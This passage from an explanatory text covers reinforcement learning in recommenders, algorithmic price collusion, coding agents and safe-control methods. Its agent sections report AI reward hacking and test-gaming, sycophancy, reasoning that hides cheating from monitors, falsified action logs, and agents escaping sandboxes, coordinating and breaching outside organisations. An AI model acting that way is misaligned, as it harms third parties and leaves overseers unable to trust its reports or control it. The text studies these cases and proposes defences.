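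In advertising, the action may be which advert to show or how much to bid for a space. Chen and colleagues note that companies have used bandit algorithms for display advertising. These algorithms balance trying out different adverts against getting immediate results, but usually ignore how an advert changes the user's later behaviour. *ReCast* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to advert recommendation. In a test on recorded data, the share of first suggestions that matched the target advert rose from 1.38% to 1.60%. Such a test can't show whether people would buy more or how competing advertisers would change their bids.

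### When a reward favours changing the user

Suppose a user watches five hours of woodworking videos a week. If a recommender shows angry political clips instead, the user watches three hours a week for the first four weeks, then develops a taste for them and watches eight hours a week. The political clips produce less viewing than woodworking over four weeks (12 hours against 20) but more over 20 weeks (140 hours against 100). A policy trained to maximise long-term viewing can therefore learn to change the user's taste, because the reward measures hours watched and not whether the user would have wanted the change.

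YouTube's return covered only 4 to 10 hours, so it gave no direct credit for a taste that takes weeks to develop. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses short horizons as a way to stop policies from learning to influence users this slowly. But a policy with a short horizon can still change tastes as a side effect, and the horizon leaves out slow benefits, such as learning the guitar.

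*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested the problem on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to recommendations. It compared an ordinary policy with one that lost reward for causing unwanted changes, and scored both against three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary policy | Penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
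| Those users had after the policy's recommendations | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary policy looks better only when judged by the preferences it helped create. An operator who measures satisfaction at the end of a trial would see the result in the first row and choose that policy.

Starting preferences aren't a perfect standard either, since someone who discovers chess through a recommendation may be glad of it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes research arguing that designers should make avoiding manipulation an explicit goal. Designers would then have to decide which preference changes count as manipulation, because a penalty doesn't define that.

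The simulation shows that a reward can favour changing users' preferences if those preferences respond as the researchers programmed them to. It doesn't show how easily real preferences change. Live tests on commercial platforms confirm that a new policy changes what people click, watch and buy within days or weeks. But clicks and viewing hours can rise either because people's tastes have changed or because the recommendations match their existing tastes better, so these tests neither confirm nor rule out the simulated effect.

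Researchers could separate the two by giving random groups of users different policies for several months, then showing everyone the same recommendations and comparing their choices. Few outsiders can run such a trial on a commercial platform. *WatchLens* (2026) provides an open-source video site for such experiments, but it runs on a single server, and people in a study may behave differently from people relaxing at home.

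### How two sellers can learn to keep prices high

Two neighbouring shops may both earn more at high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts prices.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs could reach this outcome by trial and error. Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market, and in each period both simultaneously chose from 15 prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program had a table of 225 states and 3,375 values. The reward was profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The programs first chose at random and explored less over time. They exchanged no messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.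 The researchers treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured the result as a profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if both sellers acted as one monopoly. The average gain was 85% over 1,000 sessions with the main settings and ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration.

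The market's demand formula shows why neither program cuts its price. With a production cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. If both programs charge 1.78, the most common price in sessions where they settled on the same one, each earns 0.32 per period. A program that cuts its price to 1.58 earns 0.35 in that period, about 10% more. But Q-learning also counts the value of the next state, which now includes a low price. If the rival's response lowers that value by more than about 0.5%, the cut is unprofitable overall. Each program can learn this because it tries price cuts at random during exploration and records the results.

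After training the programs, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it.

Programs priced almost competitively when they couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profit. These tests are good evidence that retaliation sustained the high prices. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but the gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

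### Objections to the experiment

With settings in the middle of the tested range, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising much earlier and that firms could train their programs before using them. Prior training only partly solves the problem, though. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Faster algorithms might shorten the learning time further, but the researchers didn't test them.

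The market was also simple. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the gain stayed between 70% and 80%. When a third seller or a firm's only competitor entered and left unpredictably, the gain fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable. The researchers made these changes one at a time, whereas a real market may have all of them at once. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs, which make it impossible for a rival to tell whether a lower price reflects cheaper supplies or an attempt to take its customers.

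The range of 70% to 90% partly addresses the objection that the result depends on the chosen settings, but it covers only one family of algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that other algorithms, or mixtures of algorithms, can make a market either more or less competitive.

High prices can also come from bad learning. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could retaliate. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. Customers pay more whether programs have learned to retaliate or merely learned badly, but in the second case a better-informed competitor could profitably undercut the sellers.

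### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

Clark, Ershov and their co-authors couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from four measures of pricing behaviour: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the time the software became available.

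Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, because headquarters may help pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would add 1.2 cents a litre for a station earning 8 cents. The estimate could be wrong if brands introduced other changes at the same time.

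Margins did not increase at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The rise was almost 40% compared with markets where none adopted it. An earlier version of the paper, by Assad and colleagues, put the rise at 28% in two-station markets. Weaker competition explains this pattern better than good demand forecasting does, because good forecasting should also help a station without competitors.

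After all the stations in a market had adopted, they became quicker to match price cuts but not price increases. The researchers identified adopters partly by their speed of response, which accounts for some of this change, so the difference between cuts and increases is more informative.

The study is strong evidence that a change in pricing technology raised margins, but weaker evidence that it did so through the mechanism in the Q-learning experiment. Nobody observed the algorithms, so the stations may have used reinforcement learning, fixed rules or software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities survey the software that stations use, because a shared supplier and independent learning require different remedies.

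### Competition law in 2025 and 2026

Agreeing to fix prices is illegal even when software carries out the agreement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a 2016 British case in which two poster sellers on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their software to follow the agreement. Prosecution is much harder when independent programs learn to keep prices high. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that the main US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and similar prices alone don't prove one.

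Lawmakers have focused on competitors that share pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices, and makes it easier to bring an antitrust case. New York and Connecticut have also passed restrictions. California's provisions probably wouldn't cover two sellers that use separate programs, because they share no algorithm.

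Courts are also testing the older law. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US appeals court ruling of 29 July 2026 about casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same software and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court found the price-fixing claim plausible but accepted that using an algorithm isn't necessarily anticompetitive. The ruling doesn't establish that the hotels broke the law.

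Arman Oruc, a lawyer interviewed in Goodwin's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*, argues that firms may innocently choose the same pricing software because it works well. According to the interview, Seattle and San Francisco have nevertheless banned such software in housing, and New York's law faces a legal challenge. Oruc's argument is stronger for software that uses only public data than for software that pools competitors' private records.

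Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports a warning from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that pricing algorithms, including AI agents acting for rival firms, can collude. It also says the European Commission has made algorithmic pricing an enforcement priority. According to the Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices*, an October 2026 newsletter article, 24 US states are considering further laws and a ban in Maryland is already in force. Some state measures target surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to charge customers different prices. This can harm customers even when a seller has no rival to collude with.

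### Why simulators predict people and rivals poorly

No physical law determines how a shopper or a competitor will respond, and past records show only how they responded to earlier policies.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day at €10 each. Each unit costs the shop €6, so its daily profit is €400. A cut to €9 once raised sales to 150, so a simulator based on the shop's records predicts a profit of €450. But a rival has since installed software that matches price cuts within minutes, so the same cut now raises sales only to 110, and profit falls to €330. The shop can update the simulator with this result, but the rival's policy may change again, partly in response to what the shop does next.

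Regulators face the same difficulty when they test pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspected programs and test them in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs before firms use them, with a warning if a program retaliates against price cuts to keep prices high. Such tests could expose retaliation that would be hard to prove from prices alone. However, trained programs' profit gain dropped when they met new partners, which suggests that coordination depends heavily on the particular pair. A regulator who tests a program against an invented competitor could miss collusion with the real one, so the test should include the programs that actually compete, along with what they have already learned.

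## Language-model agents trained on simulated software tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task with tools, for example by reading files, editing them and running programs. The model is the policy, the text and commands it writes are its actions, and the results the tools return are its observations. Simulated software tasks are usually more realistic than simulated markets, because developers can copy software almost exactly but can't copy shoppers or rival firms.

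### One round of training

Suppose an online shop's code charges customers twice if they double-click the payment button. The developer copies the code into a sandbox, a computing environment that should be isolated from other systems, and gives the agent the bug report. The agent searches the code, edits a file, runs the program and reads the result, perhaps for dozens of steps. When it stops, a grader scores the work. Here the grader runs tests that the agent can't see and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

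Cursor, which sells a code editor, trains its Composer models in development environments with tools that include a terminal and a search of the whole codebase. According to notes on a Cursor talk from AI Engineer, the computers running the model send tool requests to separate environment servers during an attempt and receive the results. After each update, the computers running the model receive the new weights for the next attempts.

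Developers can train these agents with GRPO, as some do for recommenders, treating several attempts at the same task as the group. If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts. GRPO usually also rescales these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

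Now suppose the task is impossible because the developer forgot to copy a file that the tests need. The agent fails honestly in seven attempts. In the eighth, it finds the grader's record of results and changes "fail" to "pass". The average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average, and cheating is the only behaviour that training encourages on this task.

Instead of relying on tests, developers can use a second language model or human raters to grade work that has no single right answer, such as a report. Tests cover only what someone thought to check, persuasive text can sway a model's grade, and people may rate an answer highly because it pleases them.

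### Who supplies the environments

An environment consists of the copied software, the tasks and the grader. Cursor and OpenAI run their own. Researchers also release some for free. For example, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, published four coding environments with deliberate loopholes alongside their paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

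A company can train an agent from a model that another company built. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor based Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A business that buys such an agent therefore depends on training choices at two or more companies and may know little about the tasks and graders they used.

### Training on live use

A programmer's computer is relatively easy to simulate. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the hardest part is modelling the person who directs the agent. Cursor therefore supplements simulated training with data from real users.

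It first did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

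$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab benefits from making a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Cursor updates Composer in a cycle that takes about five hours. It collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. In a trial that compared versions on live users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. These measures also resemble the user responses used to calculate the reward, so they are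 weak evidence that the code itself improved.

The post describes two cases of reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

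Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because real users complain and each failed hack works like a bug report. This is persuasive for broken code, which a programmer soon notices, but much less so when users like the result of the hack.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

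The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer would score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one would score 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

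OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used. In its early assessment, it said that several changes, including the new use of ratings, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. It said the ratings probably contributed, but did not report a comparison with a model trained without them.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The live trial couldn't correct the flaw in the reward because the trial and the reward both relied on users' immediate approval. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

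The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

### When cheating spreads beyond the task

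In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which those cheats worked.

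The Anthropic researchers found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions present the cheat as acceptable. A model trained with these instructions still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to learn a general habit of doing what it was told not to do.

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training environments or model weights, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's two open models did.

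Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests. The four Olmo runs in the document version scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. In the highest-scoring run, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test. That test accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points, so the average gives a poor idea of how the model would behave elsewhere.

The researchers also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed, to isolate the effect of cheating. The larger Olmo model trained with loopholes was significantly more misaligned than the one trained without them. The result for the smaller model was less clear because the version trained without loopholes had also become more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models cheated consistently but didn't consistently misbehave in other ways. A developer who catches a model cheating therefore has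 good reason to test it for other misconduct, but can't assume there is any.

The study also found that models trained with a higher penalty for moving away from the original model more often wrote reasoning that described an honest solution and then cheated. A monitor that relied on this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, would have missed those cases.

### A capability estimate that depends on how cheating counts

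Cheating also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

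METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. Its detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic tools. The estimate depends almost entirely on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
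|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest includes credit for finding bugs in the test. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

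METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

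In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside their test environment to look for a way to cheat and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

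METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal service. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the task set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

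Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal service and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

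Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

Investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the grader worked. Many agents had already written that their task was impossible and had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they held back because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully without the attack.

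Neither account describes harm to Hugging Face as a goal. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But according to METR, agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

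The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained falsified records of an agent's own actions, all small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Both findings can be true only if those logs were different from the records METR received.

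### How training contributed

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent gained control of the underlying system, changed the time there and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

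This is the missing-file problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the size of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Its analysis is good evidence that training rewarded the behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much this training contributed to the incident, because OpenAI doesn't report training a comparable model without the faulty tasks.

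METR's investigation didn't cover training. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these systems as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs, which could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's breaches and the pauses that followed

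Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three models, one of them internal, had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A misconfigured test can cause harm even if the agent follows its instructions exactly. For example, an agent told to attack a practice target may attack a real company if it is given the wrong address.

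OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI has also restricted network access from its research systems and added independent layers of isolation. It now monitors agents' written reasoning during training and testing of its most capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

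These measures didn't prevent another escape. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause in training, covering its most capable models.

### What a company should ask for and do

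A company buying an agent should ask how the supplier counted cheating in its test results, and what the score is under each way of counting it. If the supplier can't say how often the agent cheated, the score may reflect the test's loopholes more than the agent's ability.

The buyer should then test the agent with the same instructions, tools and permissions it will have at work. In preliminary results, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside a task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and tools used in its products. Those results don't cover a customer who connects the same model to different tools. A buyer whose agent may change every five hours also needs either a fixed version or tests that run automatically after each update.

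A company that trains its own agent should check that each task can be completed, and reward the agent for reporting one that can't. Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a correct report that the task is impossible earns 0.3. If the grader misses 60% of cheating and gives zero for the cheating it catches, cheating earns 0.6 on average, which is still more than the agent would get for reporting. Cheating earns less than reporting only if the penalty for each detected case is more than 0.75.

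Rewarding such reports can teach the agent to give up on hard tasks. If the grader can't distinguish an impossible task from a hard one and gives every report a reward of 0.3, the agent will score higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 30%. Composer's unnecessary questions came from a similar flaw. The trainer can look for both problems by having people read samples of the highest-scoring attempts and of the tasks that the agent declined.

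Buyers and trainers need to limit what an agent can reach if it ignores its instructions. It should have no passwords or network access beyond what the task requires, and agents working on separate tasks shouldn't share a service where they can leave messages. The company also needs to decide in advance who can stop a run and which alerts require them to do so. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the source of the activity, but the run continued.

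## Keeping a policy within safety limits

A policy trained with a penalty for breaking a limit can still break it when doing so raises the total reward. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, notes that such penalties give no hard guarantee that any single decision will stay within the limit. Engineers can make a limit firmer by training the policy under a constraint or by placing a safeguard between the policy and the equipment.

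### Training under a constraint

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures only harm, such as degree-hours above 4 °C in the cold store. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the problem, which for a single cost is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The engineer chooses how much harm is acceptable and doesn't have to put a price on it.

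Training still uses a price, but finds it automatically. The usual method combines both aims in one formula, the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\right]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round, the program measures the cost $C$ and updates the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta(C-d)\right)$$

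The penalty for each unit of harm rises when the policy's harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. The penalty stops at zero because a negative penalty would reward harm.

In the cold store, letting the food warm for an evening saved €30 and added 8 degree-hours, so it pays at any price below €3.75 per degree-hour. Suppose the limit is 1 degree-hour per evening, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the price is €3.70. The policy lets the food warm, and the price rises by 0.1 × (8 − 1) = €0.70 to €4.40. If the policy adapts fully in each round, it then keeps the store cold, and the price falls by €0.10 a round. After seven rounds the price is back at €3.70, and the policy lets the food warm again. Over the eight rounds, warming averages 1 degree-hour per evening, which satisfies the limit.

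Real training oscillates in a similar way, so the timing of the stop matters, because the operator deploys one policy and not the average of eight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the update to the integral term of a PID controller and describes a method that adds the proportional and derivative terms to reduce the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a further improvement, but only in simulation.

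Smoother training doesn't fix the deeper weakness that the limit applies to average cost across runs. If 999 runs are harmless and one has a cost of 100, the average is 0.1, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that with neural networks, even the average isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit.

One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does. The worst 1% of the thousand runs, ten in all, have an average cost of 10, far above the limit. But training can only respond to a disaster that occurs in its data, and a batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing an event that happens once in a thousand runs.

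Constraints can keep a policy within safety limits much better than penalties can. In tests of four-legged robots, *LoComposition* (2026) found that a policy trained with penalties broke the joint-torque limit about 15 times as often as one trained with constraints.

To train a policy under a safety constraint, an engineer needs a way to measure the harm and an environment in which it can occur. Successful training keeps the average harm within the limit in that environment. The average may exceed the limit if the simulator is inaccurate or operating conditions change.

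### Action masks and clamps

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the calculation, which rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)\,M(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b|s)\,M(s,b)}$$

The action mask $M$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. For example, a boiler policy might assign a probability of 50% to running at 4 megawatts, 30% to 2 megawatts and 20% to zero. If the mask forbids 4 megawatts because the tank is nearly at its temperature limit, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 60% and 40%. The engineer also has to specify a default action in case the mask forbids every action.

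A clamp can keep changes to a continuous setting within safety limits. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves in hotels that limits each change to 10 percentage points every five minutes. A faulty command would therefore take at least 50 minutes to fully open a closed valve. The clamp also applies to corrections, so closing the valve again takes just as long.

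Masks and clamps require the engineer to know in advance which actions are dangerous in which states. They guarantee that a forbidden action never reaches the equipment, provided the sensors identify the state correctly, but the permitted actions can still lead to poor results.

Limits are harder to set when the harm is discomfort rather than damage. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of a learned heating controller that adjusted a heat pump's thermostat setting in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), but it kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

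### Shields that check actions against a model

A policy can put a plant into an unsafe state through a series of actions that each look harmless. A shield uses a model of the plant to check where an action could lead.

The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action in each state before training starts, then masks the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In small simulated mazes with lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% led to only a few violations. An operator has to check what period the threshold covers, because a boiler policy that took a fresh 0.1% risk of failure every hour would almost certainly cause a failure within a year.

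It is impossible to calculate every risk in advance for a large plant, so another kind of shield simulates only the proposed action and checks whether a backup controller could bring the plant to safety from the resulting state. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over from the current state, which passed the same check one step earlier.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) tested shielding on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Without the shield, the learned policy was safe in its original task but almost never safe when the task lasted longer. With the shield, it was safe every time in both tasks, though it earned less reward in the original one.

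A shield needs a definition of the unsafe states and a model that includes every important hazard. It guarantees safety, or a maximum level of risk, only within that model. Errors in the model, such as assuming that a tank is evenly mixed when it isn't, void the guarantee and can also make the shield block good actions.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far a system is from its limit. For a tank that must stay below 90 °C, it can be $h = 90 - T$, where $T$ is the temperature. The tank is safe while $h$ is zero or more. In the form used by *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), every action must satisfy

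$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that one step may use up. If the tank starts safe, then after $t$ steps $h$ is at least $(1-\kappa)^t h(x_0)$, which can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

At each step, a safety filter looks at the actions that satisfy the inequality and chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal. The 100-cubic-metre tank from earlier warms by 0.57 °C a minute at 4 megawatts. If $\kappa$ is 0.02 per minute, a tank at 60 °C may warm by 0.6 °C in the next minute, so the filter permits full power. At 80 °C it may warm by only 0.2 °C, so the filter cuts the power to 1.4 megawatts. At 89 °C, the filter allows only 0.14 megawatts. The filter slows the heating as the tank nears its temperature limit, but the policy can still choose any power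 up to the maximum allowed.

The engineer needs a model of how each action changes $h$, an accurate measurement of the state, and equipment strong enough to carry out the correction. With all three, the system stays within the limit at every step, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost provides.

Small model errors weaken the guarantee, but it still bounds how far the temperature can exceed the limit. If the tank warms by up to 0.02 °C a minute more than the model predicts, the temperature can go at most 0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 1 °C above the limit. The engineer can allow for this by setting the filter's limit to 89 °C. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that errors in estimating the state have a similar effect.

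Delay is harder to handle, because a filter can't change commands that are already on their way. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore applies the filter to the state predicted for the moment the new command takes effect.

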